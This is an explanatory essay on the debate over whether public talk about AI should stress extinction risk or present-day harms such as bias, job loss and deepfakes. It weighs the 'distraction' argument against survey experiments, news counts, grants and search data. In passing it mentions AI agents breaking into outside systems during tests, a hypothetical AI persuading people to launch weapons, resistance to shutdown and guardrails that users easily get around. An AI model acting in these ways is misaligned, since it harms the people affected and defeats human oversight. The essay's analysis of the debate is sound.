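# How public debate about AI risk should change: the arguments over framing and over who gets to speak

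## What the dispute is about and who takes part

Since 2023 researchers, company employees, politicians, journalists and campaigners have argued in public about how people should talk about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). Much of the argument is over whether to focus on existential risk or present-day harms. Existential risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent, severe loss of human control over the future. Present-day harms come from AI systems already in use, and include biased decisions, deepfakes, job loss and harm to people who talk to chatbots. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, listed others in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023), including misinformation, the concentration of economic power and damage to the environment.

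The clearest difference between the two subjects is whether the system that does the damage is in use today. They differ less clearly in certainty and size, because it can be hard to trace a lost job to an AI system, and some writers expect existential risk to grow out of many smaller harms.

### What a framing does

The argument is also about framing, the choice of which aspect of an issue to stress. The communication scholar Robert Entman set out the concept in a 1993 article, which a Danish journal reprinted as *Framing* (2015). In his view, someone who frames an issue selects some parts of reality and makes them prominent, and so promotes a definition of the problem, an explanation of its cause, a moral judgement or a remedy. A text may do all four or only one or two.

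An invented case shows the mechanism. A large firm buys an AI tool that reads job applications, scores them and rejects the weakest before any recruiter has looked. Three people could describe this tool truthfully and have very little in common:

| Described as | What is wrong | Who is responsible | What should happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bias problem | Women get lower scores than equally qualified men | The developers, or the firm whose past hiring supplied the training data | Audits, enforcement of discrimination law, compensation |
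| A jobs problem | Recruiters lose their work | The managers who replaced them | Bargaining rights, retraining, severance pay |
| A loss-of-control problem | Nobody at the firm can explain or overrule the scores, and firms are handing more decisions to more capable systems | The companies that build and sell systems they do not understand | A human veto, tests before release, limits on building more powerful systems |

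One remedy does not replace another. If the firm corrects the scores for women, the recruiters are still out of work and the scores are still unexplained.

AI professionals disagree about who or what is to blame for bias in AI. Jacy Reese Anthis, Erik Brynjolfsson and James Evans asked about bias, among other things, in 57 interviews with AI professionals in 2021 and 2023 for *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026). The most common answer blamed the data, which in effect excuses the engineers. Some interviewees blamed developers, saying that only developers know how the system works. Others thought responsibility was too diffuse to fall on anyone in particular, and one denied that an AI could be biased at all.

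Entman's best-known evidence that such a choice sways an audience is an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When the safe option was described as saving 200 people, 72 percent chose it. When the same option was described as leaving 400 people dead, 22 percent did. The experiment varied only the wording of a single outcome, whereas the three descriptions of the hiring tool bring up different facts. A survey result that Entman also reports is closer to the hiring example. A majority supported the rights of people with AIDS when the question raised civil liberties, and a majority supported compulsory testing when it raised public health.

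Entman gave equal weight to what a frame leaves out. Before the Gulf War of 1991, he argued, American elites debated whether to go to war immediately or try sanctions first, with war probably to follow. Hardly anyone raised negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait, so journalists did not treat it as news and it never gathered supporters. Critics of extinction warnings worry that present-day harms will be neglected in a similar way. But Entman also insisted that readers do not necessarily adopt a text's frame, because they bring their own ideas to what they read.

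### Two appeals in 2023

Specialists had argued over these matters for years before two short documents brought the dispute into the newspapers. In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The signatories called on all AI laboratories to publicly and verifiably stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not do so quickly. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, which outside auditors would oversee. The letter left existing products alone. Its longer-term demands included new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, watermarks for synthetic media and legal liability for harm.

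Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories on 29 March, and the total has since reached 31,810. The institute's list of prominent signatories from that May includes Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for work on neural networks; Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook; the economist Daron Acemoglu; Elon Musk; and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The institute conceded within days that someone had also added the names of people who never signed.

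The letter covered more than extinction. Its best-known passage is four questions about propaganda, the automation of jobs, machines that might replace humanity, and loss of control over civilisation. The first footnote lists both Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a founding book on existential risk, and *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues on the harms of large language models. Gebru soon criticised the letter.

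The second appeal was only about extinction. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, released its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on the same footing as pandemics and nuclear war. According to its preamble, people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and the statement was meant to remove that obstacle and show how many experts shared the concern. An online announcement from the same day, *Statement on AI Extinction* (2023), expressed the hope of moving the subject further into the Overton window, the range of opinions that count as respectable in public debate. The appeal was meant more to change what people could say than to win a particular policy.

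The signatories included Bengio and his fellow Turing laureate Geoffrey Hinton, professors from Chinese universities, a former president of Estonia and the climate campaigner Bill McKibben. They also included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the heads of three companies building the most capable systems. None of those three appears in the institute's selection of signatories to the pause letter. The center noted in the *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) that the leaders of Meta had not signed.

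Entman's four functions help to explain the difference in who signed. The pause letter blamed laboratories racing under "unelected tech leaders" and proposed a remedy that would have set those laboratories back. The one-sentence statement names a problem and ranks its priority, but gives no cause or remedy. This was presumably meant to let everyone from a disarmament scholar to a chief executive sign it, but it also left readers to wonder about the chief executives' motives. On the day of the release, the *Los Angeles Times* article *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) raised the possibility that it was a marketing ploy. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, had named misinformation and malicious use as immediate risks in the press release, but the statement itself did not mention them. Within weeks, a *Nature* editorial called for an end to talk of an AI doomsday.

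### Three factions and the people they leave out

Later that year, the security specialist Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders tried to sort the speakers into camps in their essay *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*. Some people describe the dangers of AI in terms of safety, others in terms of ethics or integrity, and others in terms of national security and economics. Schneier and Sanders read these words as clues to what each speaker wants.

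Schneier and Sanders call those who warn of existential risk "doomsayers", a group led by Hinton and Bengio. They see a wealthy circle behind this group, with ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with given resources, and to longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in today's choices. They complain that many researchers in this camp keep developing the technology they warn about.

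The "reformers" focus on harms that AI already causes or worsens. The essay's examples include policing that falls hardest on people of colour, software that marks down résumés with feminine wording, and the traumatic, low-paid work that contractors in Kenya did for OpenAI. The group includes Safiya Umoja Noble, Cathy O'Neil, Joy Buolamwini and Gebru.

The "warriors" talk about terrorists with dangerous tools and a race against China. Schneier and Sanders suspect that money is often involved. They place Altman and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta in this group because, they argue, the regulation these men favour would be expensive for start-ups to obey. They also include Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, who warns lawmakers about China while investing in the sector.

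The scheme is a useful starting point, but Schneier and Sanders are parties to the dispute. They write that they agree with the reformers' concerns, and they recommend curbs on corporate power and a publicly run AI project. Few people would call themselves doomsayers. The groups also overlap. Altman, whom the essay classes as a warrior, had signed the extinction statement a few months before, and the pause letter contained demands that a reformer could support, such as liability for harm.

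The bigger gap concerns people who have no camp at all. The essay mentions workers as victims and mass unemployment as a fear, but no trade union takes a position in it. Parents' groups and religious bodies are missing. China appears only as the rival the warriors invoke, and no government outside the West speaks for itself. That leaves nobody to make the case in the jobs row of the table above. Yet unions were already in the news at the time. When Anthis and colleagues ran a statistical search for recurring topics in 371,312 newspaper articles from 2018 to mid-2024, one of the topics was the Hollywood strike, with "unions" among its most characteristic words.

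By late 2026 the list of participants has changed in other ways too. Campaigners outside the research world have organised. PauseAI, a movement founded by a Dutch software entrepreneur in May 2023, demands a halt to the most powerful systems. Accelerationists, who barely figure in the 2023 essay, have gained power in Washington. They hold that AI is moving too slowly and that regulation threatens to stifle it. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, a newsletter introduction to interviews from late 2025, cites two of them in the Trump administration. David Sacks, then the White House's lead on AI, declared the doomers' story wrong, and the adviser Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent human-level AI "a distraction".

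Reformers had been making the same complaint about distraction for years, but with the opposite purpose. They wanted officials to regulate present-day harms instead, while Krishnan and Sacks had no such plan. Since then, anyone who hears that talk of extinction is a distraction has had to ask which issues the speaker thinks it draws attention away from.

Individuals have changed their positions as well. In the same interviews, Hinton counts Schmidt among the people now "hard to dismiss" who say AI is dangerous, and describes a trip the two made to China to discuss the danger with the party secretary of Shanghai. He came away thinking Chinese leaders understand the dangers better than others do. This is his impression from one meeting, but in his account China takes part in the conversation.

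The Future of Life Institute, a staunch "doomsayer" organisation, has itself widened its work. In September 2025 it published a *Statement on Superintelligence*, which has drawn 134,015 signatures. The signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities, until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. In March 2026 the institute took up the reformers' subject as well, announcing work with the state of Florida on harm from AI companions, chatbots that people use as friends or partners. The work includes training for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm.

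### Questions that the quarrel runs together

A person could believe that existential risk is serious, that chief executives are the wrong people to warn of it, and that the word "extinction" makes audiences stop listening. These beliefs are consistent because each concerns a different question.

What people should talk about depends partly on facts, such as how likely and how bad the various dangers are, and partly on values, such as how much weight to give a remote catastrophe compared with a present injustice. It also depends on whether attention to one subject takes attention away from the other. The institute argued in 2023 that the two were "not mutually exclusive challenges".

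The question of who should be heard is about trust. A speaker's motives don't affect whether a claim is true, so Schneier and Sanders's reading of interests cannot by itself refute Hinton. But most people cannot check forecasts about AI and have to go by what they know of the forecaster. Money is one clue, and it can count in a speaker's favor when an insider gives something up to speak, as Jacob Coxon did when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning that AI could kill all humans. The superintelligence statement gives another answer to who should be heard. It makes public support a condition alongside scientific agreement, which gives people without expertise a say in the outcome as well as a right to an explanation.

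Finding out how a way of talking affects opinion and policy takes experiments, surveys and historical evidence, whatever the speaker's intentions. One professional told Anthis and colleagues that any mention of something "catastrophic" made him stop listening. The researchers also describe how audiences can take in only half of a message. A campaigner says that superintelligence is coming and the industry therefore needs strict rules, but investors hear only that superintelligence is coming. The researchers consider this mechanism plausible but did not measure its effect. Altman has credited Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most persistent advocates of slowing AI down, with a critical part in the decision to found OpenAI.

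Measurement would not resolve a problem that Entman raised about framing in general. Suppose one description of an issue wins 40 percent support for a policy, another wins 50 percent and a third wins 60 percent. The third is the most effective, but that does not show that 60 percent of the public really supports the policy, or that a democratic government ought to act on that figure. To say which figure is true, the rival camps would have to agree on which description was fair.

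## Whether talk of extinction distracts from present-day harms

People who work on present-day harms object to extinction warnings mainly because they think the warnings distract from those harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) call this claim the distraction hypothesis and reject it in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Their finding is narrower than the title suggests, because they tested what individual people worry about, while most of the critics who made the claim had regulators, journalists and companies in mind.

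### The argument and its premises

The argument became well known in 2023. Within days of the pause letter, Bender, Gebru and their co-authors on the *Stochastic Parrots* paper replied through DAIR (2023), the research institute Gebru founded. "It is dangerous to distract ourselves with a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse," they wrote. They thought the letter ignored harms such as the exploitation of workers, mass theft of data, a flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They agreed with some of its recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, which they had proposed themselves in 2021, but complained that hype about powerful digital minds overshadowed them. They also thought that such language shifted blame from the companies that build the systems to the systems themselves.

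The *Nature* editorial of that June was headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editors argued that the idea of an all-powerful machine fuels competition between nations, which brings in investment and weakens the case for regulating the industry. They said it also lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation and leaves other communities out.

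Alex Hanna, director of research at DAIR, and Bender argued in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* that company laboratories were steering regulators towards imaginary scenarios, and that regulators and the public "must not fall for this maneuver". They pointed instead to wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and management software that cheats workers of wages. According to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), Bender later told the BBC that the companies were distracting people from environmental destruction and the exploitation of labour.

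No single one of these texts sets out the whole argument, but together they come to something like this:

1. Attention is limited, for institutions as well as for individuals.
2. Talk of extinction uses up attention that present-day harms would otherwise get.
3. Present-day harms deserve that attention more.
4. So public debate should shift from extinction to present-day harms.

Blake Richards and three co-authors defended the first premise in the magazine *Noema* in the summer of 2023. They added that people take cues from one another about what to pay attention to. If so, a few prominent warnings could shift the whole public's attention.

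Even if people's attention is limited, talk of extinction distracts from present-day harms such as biased software only if people would otherwise have been likely to read about those harms. Someone who spends ten minutes on an article about rogue AI might instead have read about biased software, or about an unrelated subject such as football.

Critics defend the third premise mostly by appealing to certainty. Police have already arrested people because of faulty face matches, whereas humans have not yet lost control of civilisation to AI. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), an essay published the day after the extinction statement, adds that a global priority has to be urgent as well as important. It contrasts AI with the statement's other two examples, pandemics and nuclear war, because one pandemic was still going on and the fighting in Ukraine had made nuclear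 war an imminent threat. On this view, company leaders who believed that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone should have been shutting down their data centres.

The philosopher Huw Price and the historian Matthew Connelly disagreed with the editorial. Both had led Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, so they had a stake in the matter. Their reply, *Nature and the Machines* (2023), applied a rule from safety engineering that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. They used commercial aviation's rate of roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights as a very crude upper limit on the risk that people should accept from AI that could end the species. They argued that the editors of *Nature* had no way of knowing that AI was within this limit, though they did not claim that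 it exceeded it.

The distraction argument depends largely on a separate question, which is how much evidence we should require before taking a feared disaster seriously. Someone who thinks extinction is the graver danger would welcome the shift of attention that the critics deplore. So the argument is unlikely to persuade anyone who doesn't already think present-day harms deserve that attention more.

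Neither reason in the *Nature* editorial fits the four steps, because neither is about scarce attention. Governments could race to build military AI, and executives could dominate hearings, even if newspapers doubled their coverage of bias. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) therefore rebuilds the argument around four supposed effects of extinction talk. Such talk is said to inflate hype and investment, let technology executives dominate policy discussions while they ask to regulate themselves, help companies frame the debate around the future, and lead politicians to aim their bills at systems that do not exist yet. A second premise then links these effects to neglect of present-day harms.

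For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues asked whether it occurs, whether extinction talk causes it and whether it would draw attention away from current harms. Funding for generative AI, for example, grew nearly eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion, but they saw no evidence that talk of extinction was the cause. They thought it simpler to assume that ChatGPT had set off both the investment and the worry. Even if talk of extinction had raised investment, some of the money could have gone to work on current problems. They judged the distraction argument as a whole "largely unsupported", though this does not show that it is false. One of them works for the Future of Life Institute.

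### Where distraction could occur

Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to fight bias in AI, warned in October 2023 that playing down existing harms would shift resources and lawmakers' attention away from them. Other critics were concerned about distracting the press or the public. These claims need different kinds of evidence.

| Where | What distraction would look like | What could mislead |
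|---|---|---|
| Individual concern | People who hear about extinction become less worried about bias, job loss or deepfakes | The survey question itself reminds people of harms they had stopped thinking about |
| News coverage | Present-day harms lose their share of AI stories when extinction stories multiply | Total coverage of AI grows, so the number of stories about bias rises even as their share falls |
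| Research money | Funders cut grants for work on present-day harms, or send nearly all new money to existential risk | Grants run for years, so a change of heart shows up late |
| Lawmaking | Committees drop or delay bills on present-day harms to make room for bills on catastrophe | Bills die for other reasons, such as lobbying or an election |

In all four places the hypothesis is about what would have happened without the extinction warnings. Interest in almost everything to do with AI rose after ChatGPT came out at the end of 2022, so newspapers could have printed more about bias every month since then and still have printed less than they would have without the warnings. A rise in attention to present-day harms therefore does not refute the hypothesis, and a fall would not confirm it until somebody had ruled out other causes.

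### The experiments on individual concern

An experiment avoids this problem because it includes a group of people who never hear the warning. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three experiments with 10,800 people from Prolific, an online survey panel. They preregistered all three, recording their hypotheses in advance. Study 1 began on 1 February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, Study 2 on 21 May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 on 13 June with 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part in more than one.

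Each study had four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with their opening lines, one group about AI as an existential threat, another about present-day harms, and the third about benefits. The control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in the answers would come from the content and not from a newspaper's style or politics.

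Participants then rated existential risks, present-day harms and benefits. In Study 1 they rated how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, each outcome, on a scale of 1 to 5. Hoes and Gilardi later suspected that this "capability" question mixed up how probable a harm was with how bad it would be, so in Study 2 they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened, on scales of 1 to 10. In Study 3 they asked all three questions.

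People in general thought AI more capable of causing present-day harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is surprising if they took existential harm to mean human extinction. The 10-point scale may have been too short to show a difference. Either way, the finding that people are "much more concerned" with immediate risks comes from what they think will happen, not how bad they think it would be.

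The table below shows the effect of reading the existential headlines. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses. With that many tests, some results will look significant by chance, so they also reported adjusted P values, which set a stricter standard.

| What participants rated | Study | Effect on rating | P | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risks, capability (1–5) | 1 | +0.28 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 |
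| Existential risks, capability (1–5) | 3 | +0.25 | under 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Existential risks, capability (1–10) | 3 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Present-day harms, capability (1–5) | 1 | +0.18 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 |
| Present-day harms, capability (1–5) | 3 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Present-day harms, capability (1–10) | 3 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Present-day harms, impact (1–10) | 2 | −0.42 | under 0.01 | 0.051 |
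| Present-day harms, impact (1–10) | 3 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Present-day harms, likelihood (1–10) | 2 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Present-day harms, likelihood (1–10) | 3 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |

The existential headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. If they also distracted people from present-day harms, the effects in the rows on those harms should be negative, but only one is. In Study 1, the headlines even made people rate AI as more capable of causing present-day harms, though in Study 3 that effect was smaller and no longer significant after the adjustment.

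The only negative estimate came from Study 2, where people who had read about existential threats rated the impact of present-day harms 0.42 points lower. After adjustment, the P value was 0.051, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Study 3 repeated the question with more people and found a small increase, well within chance. The results might differ because half of the participants in Study 2 were British, or because each participant in Study 2 rated only one statement per category, while those in Study 3 rated all of them. The Study 2 result could equally be a chance finding among dozens of tests.

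Study 3 found no fall, but this does not prove that there is none. Its effect of +0.11 and P value of 0.45 imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, so the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4. To show that there is no distraction, researchers would have to decide in advance what size of fall is too small to matter, then collect enough data to rule out a larger one. Accordingly, Hoes and Gilardi conclude more mildly in the body of the article than in its title, saying that they found no consistent evidence that existential warnings systematically distract.

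The design also leaves out most of what the critics described. Participants read five headlines in a single sitting, whereas readers in 2023 saw such stories for months, from people they trusted or disliked. Members of an online panel may also read a news item more attentively than most people, and Hoes and Gilardi balanced their samples only for ideology and gender.

A more basic difficulty is that a participant can give every danger a 9, whereas an editor has to choose which story goes on the front page. The argument's first premise is about scarcity, which a rating scale removes. The questions also name the present-day harms, so someone who had forgotten about biased software would be reminded of it before rating it. Hoes and Gilardi did ask participants to rank risks in their first two studies, but their published test of the distraction hypothesis uses the separate ratings.

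Hoes summarized the result in a University of Zurich release, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, still treat the distraction hypothesis as contested. They count the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open whether it occurs in agenda-setting, funding and regulation.

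### News coverage

A good way to test whether talk of extinction has drawn press coverage away from present-day harms would be to count stories on each kind of harm month by month, starting well before the spring of 2023. Anthis and colleagues observe that there are still few large studies of how people talk about AI. One they review, published by Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz in 2017, examined 30 years of *The New York Times* and found a growing fear of losing control of AI, as well as hope for benefits such as better healthcare. That fear was therefore spreading in print years before the open letters.

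*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) gives the most detailed count, though as a single total rather than a series over time. The researchers used GPT-4o to extract 36,793 negative impacts of AI from 12,385 English-language articles published between January 2022 and October 2024 by outlets in the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. They also used it to sort the impacts into seven categories, and its choices closely matched their own on a sample of 300 impacts they had labelled by hand.

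Of the American articles, 37.3 percent mentioned social, economic or environmental harm, 31.1 percent malicious use, 20.2 percent discrimination and toxic content, and 20.0 percent failures of AI safety. Stories about AI escaping human control fall in the safety category, along with everyday failures such as chatbot guardrails that users can easily get around. Existential risk was therefore only part of a category that appeared in one in five articles, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it dominated the news. It may still have taken space from discrimination in particular months, which a total over almost three years cannot show.

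Because of paywalls and dead links, the researchers could count only 17.5 percent of the articles they had listed, so the sample leans towards free news sites. A single category can also cover different kinds of story. On AI safety, right-leaning American outlets wrote largely about extinction and loss of control, while left-leaning ones wrote about weak guardrails. Yet right-leaning outlets had the largest share of stories about discrimination, at 36.1 percent of their articles against 24.9 percent for left-leaning outlets. That share should have been small if stories about extinction and loss of control pushed out stories about discrimination.

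Right-leaning and left-leaning outlets meant different things by discrimination. Right-leaning outlets reported that Google's Gemini had drawn the American founding fathers as people of colour and that chatbots slanted their answers against conservatives. Left-leaning outlets reported on mortgage software that turned down applicants of colour, and on police who arrested a woman eight months pregnant after facial recognition software misidentified her. The comparison is weak evidence because right-leaning outlets supplied only 5.8 percent of the American articles.

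In the autumn of 2026, sceptics of extinction warnings pointed to a contrast in news coverage that looks like an example of distraction. Reports over the summer that AI agents had broken into outside organisations' computer systems during tests produced a few headlines. By the sceptics' reckoning, Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September drew orders of magnitude more coverage. They gave no count, and the count by Allaham and colleagues ends two years too early to cover these events.

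Even if the gap was that large, the order of events is evidence against distraction. The intrusions came first, so a resignation in September cannot have taken coverage from them when they were fresh. They were also weaker as news, because hacking stories appear every day and these involved no known harm to ordinary people. A company employee who leaves his job and says that everyone may die is a much better story. The contrast does show that editors prefer a frightening forecast to a documented event, which is a fair complaint about the press, but not that the forecast took coverage from the event.

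### Money and public interest

On funding, Swoboda and colleagues replied that money for AI ethics organisations, which mostly study present-day harms, had kept coming after 2023. Grants from two large American foundations support them as far as they go. In three cases the same foundation backed the same group both before and after the extinction warnings of spring 2023:

| Foundation and recipient | 2021 grant | 2023 grant |
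|---|---|---|
| Ford to the Algorithmic Justice League | $0.57 million over five years | $1.33 million over three years |
| Ford to DAIR | $1.00 million over three years | $1.10 million over two years |
| MacArthur to AI for the People | $0.20 million over two years | $0.35 million over two years |

Each grant was worth more per year in 2023, and the Algorithmic Justice League's almost quadrupled. In November 2023 ten American philanthropies also announced plans to spend more than $200 million on present-day harms, but gave no timetable. Two of the organisations in the table, or their leaders, had argued that year that talk of extinction was a distraction.

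The grants rule out a sudden collapse in funding, but they are thin evidence for a broad claim. Foundations can take many months to decide on a grant, so some of the 2023 money may reflect decisions made before the warnings. Three pairs of grants also don't show what happened at universities, government research councils or company laboratories, which pay for much more research. And the figures stop in 2023, so they miss any slower change since then. A better test would compare the growth of both kinds of funding over several years and estimate what each would have received without the other.

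Public interest is easier to track, at least through Google searches. Swoboda and colleagues also cite an analysis of searches from January 2022 to late 2023, by someone who works on AI governance and is closer to the people worried about existential risk. Searches for "algorithmic bias", "AI ethics" and "copyright" were all higher after the spring of 2023 than in the months between the release of ChatGPT and the first open letter. Searches for lethal autonomous weapons fell. Searches for existential risk dropped back after the spring, so the topic may not have held public attention long enough to distract from present-day harms.

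The analyst then tried to separate the effect of extinction talk from the general boom in AI. Holding general interest in AI constant, a rise of one standard deviation in searches for existential risk went with a fall of 0.3 in searches for copyright and 0.1 in searches for AI ethics. It also went with a rise of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League and 0.4 in searches for Bender. Most of the other effects were too small to tell from zero. Copyright is the topic most likely to have lost attention. But the method assumes that nothing apart from general interest in AI moved both sets of searches, which the analyst admitted was unlikely. The rise for Bender suggests that public arguments about extinction also draw attention to the critics.

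### Lawmakers' agendas

In response to Hoes and Gilardi's article, Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who had made the distraction argument himself, said that he had been wrong, though he had changed his mind more than a year before the article came out. Hoes and Gilardi had studied distraction in individual opinion, but Narayanan thought that the coalitions that press governments for new rules had not been distracted either. Since President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs as well as catastrophic risks, he had seen safety and ethics campaigners benefit many times from each other's work, even though they mostly refused to cooperate.

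The best evidence for the distraction argument comes from the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Of its four round tables on risk, three covered subjects close to existential risk and one covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers said that national governments and existing international processes could best deal with bias and misinformation. Swoboda and colleagues find this reasonable and compare it with climate summits, where delegates concentrate on global warming and leave air pollution to others. Still, a summit has a fixed number of sessions, so the argument's first premise, that attention is limited, holds there. Whether efforts against bias suffered depends on whether those other bodies did the work the organisers left to them.

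Swoboda and colleagues concede that the rules themselves can also involve trade-offs. A regulator worried about bias may require companies to remove prejudiced and toxic material from their training data. On some accounts of how AI could cause a catastrophe, that would do nothing to prevent one, and the effort would have to go into other measures.

### Whether one worry feeds another

Price and Connelly thought it absurd to suppose that concern about extinction competes with concern about present-day harms, because people can attend to both. The experiments support this reasonably well for individuals, but the argument fails for front pages and summit programmes, which have limited space.

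Their better reply was that the harms are connected. They argued that if software designed to keep people hooked on their devices is feeding a mental health crisis, society will be less able to deal with every other threat. Brauner and Chan similarly argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (*Time*, August 2023) that solving AI's current problems could help to prevent extinction. If this is right, people campaigning against extinction have their own reason to want more attention to present-day harms.

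Concern about extinction does not necessarily help reduce present-day harms, however. Someone who audits hiring software gains little from research into whether a future system might resist being switched off. But such concern could help if fear of one danger spreads to others, as the small rise in Study 1 tentatively suggests, or if it makes politicians more willing to regulate all kinds of AI.

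Some of the people most worried about extinction think present-day issues distract from it. Eliezer Yudkowsky has complained that smaller modern issues derailed the effort to keep AI from killing everyone. Hoes and Gilardi's published test does not address his complaint, because it measured only how extinction headlines affected worry about present-day harms. Both camps could feel crowded out simply because the public pays so little attention to any AI issue, even if neither has drawn attention away from the other. When Gallup asks Americans to name the country's most important problem, about half of one percent say AI or advancing technology.

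## Speculative and documented risks

People tend to call a risk documented if someone has recorded the harm, and speculative if the harm depends on systems or events that do not exist yet. Critics who put present-day harms first rely on this distinction, but few people wait for recorded harm when the stakes are high. Someone who ignores a one-in-a-thousand chance of rain would not board an aircraft with the same chance of crashing. This leaves open how much evidence a danger should need before the public worries about it.

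### The case for a high bar

*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, published in *Noema* in 2023, made the best-known case for demanding a lot of evidence of existential risk from AI. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, four AI researchers including a vice president at Google, accepted that a superintelligent AI could in principle wipe out humanity, and asked what would have to happen first.

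Richards and colleagues argued that intelligence does not decide whether one species drives out another. They were replying to some people who fear AI, who argue that more intelligent species naturally drive out less intelligent ones. In the Late Devonian period, the spread of plants changed the atmosphere and probably helped to kill off three-quarters of all species, including many that were more intelligent than plants. When one species exterminates another, it does so by competing for the same resources, by hunting or over-consuming the other species, or by changing the environment the other needs.

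AI today depends on people to mine its metals, build its chip factories and run its power stations, and people decide how many data centres to build. To become a threat, a superintelligent AI would need a fully automated economy or control over weapons of mass destruction. Richards and colleagues expected the steps towards either, which they called checkpoints, to be visible and to give people a chance to intervene. Until humanity gets closer to a checkpoint, they thought, extinction by AI should not rank with climate change, nuclear war and pandemics as a global priority. They compared it to an asteroid strike, which has happened before and on which governments still spend little. They still wanted some research on extinction to continue.

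Checkpoints help only if someone decides to stop at them. Companies automate ports and chip factories to save money, and no single decision to do so looks like the moment to call a halt. Richards and colleagues did consider that an AI might get past the checkpoints by persuading people to build power plants or launch weapons for it. Their answer was to fight today's scams and misinformation. That seems worth doing, but teaching people to spot phishing emails may not protect them from a far more capable persuader.

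They also inferred that most AI researchers must see extinction as a distant prospect because they still work in the field. This doesn't follow, since a researcher can consider extinction a near-term risk and keep working on AI. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10 percent.

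Two years later, El Louadi (2025) applied the high bar in a table in *Humanity in the Age of AI*. He listed job displacement, bias and the concentration of computing power as observable risks. He listed misaligned superintelligence, whose aims its makers did not intend, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly design better AI systems, as speculative risks, and wrote "None observed" beside both. The mathematician I. J. Good had described such an "intelligence explosion" in 1965, and El Louadi argued that sixty years without one should make people more sceptical.

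The absence of something is evidence against a theory that predicted it by now. But Good's theory was about what happens once machines design machines better than engineers do, so the decades before that point are weak evidence about it. El Louadi's stronger evidence was that human researchers had supplied every major design advance from 2023 to 2025 and that progress had followed smooth trends, but his record ends in November 2025. By September 2026, Axios was reporting dramatic leaps in AI's ability to speed up AI research. The journalist Alex Kantrowitz still described self-improving AI in his newsletter, Big Technology, as a research goal and not an inevitability.

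### The case for a low bar

Huw Price later developed the rule behind his joint reply to the *Nature* editorial, which is that the bigger the possible damage, the less evidence people need before taking a risk seriously. In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) wanted a slogan for this rule as familiar as "correlation is not causation".

He illustrated it with the space shuttle *Challenger*. The night before the January 1986 launch, Roger Boisjoly and other engineers at the company that supplied the shuttle's rubber seals argued for hours that the cold made it too dangerous to fly. NASA officials were appalled by the advice, the engineers' own managers overruled them, and seven people died. NASA's management had aimed for a one-in-100,000 risk of catastrophic failure. When the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed NASA's engineers for the official inquiry, they estimated the risk at about one in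 100.

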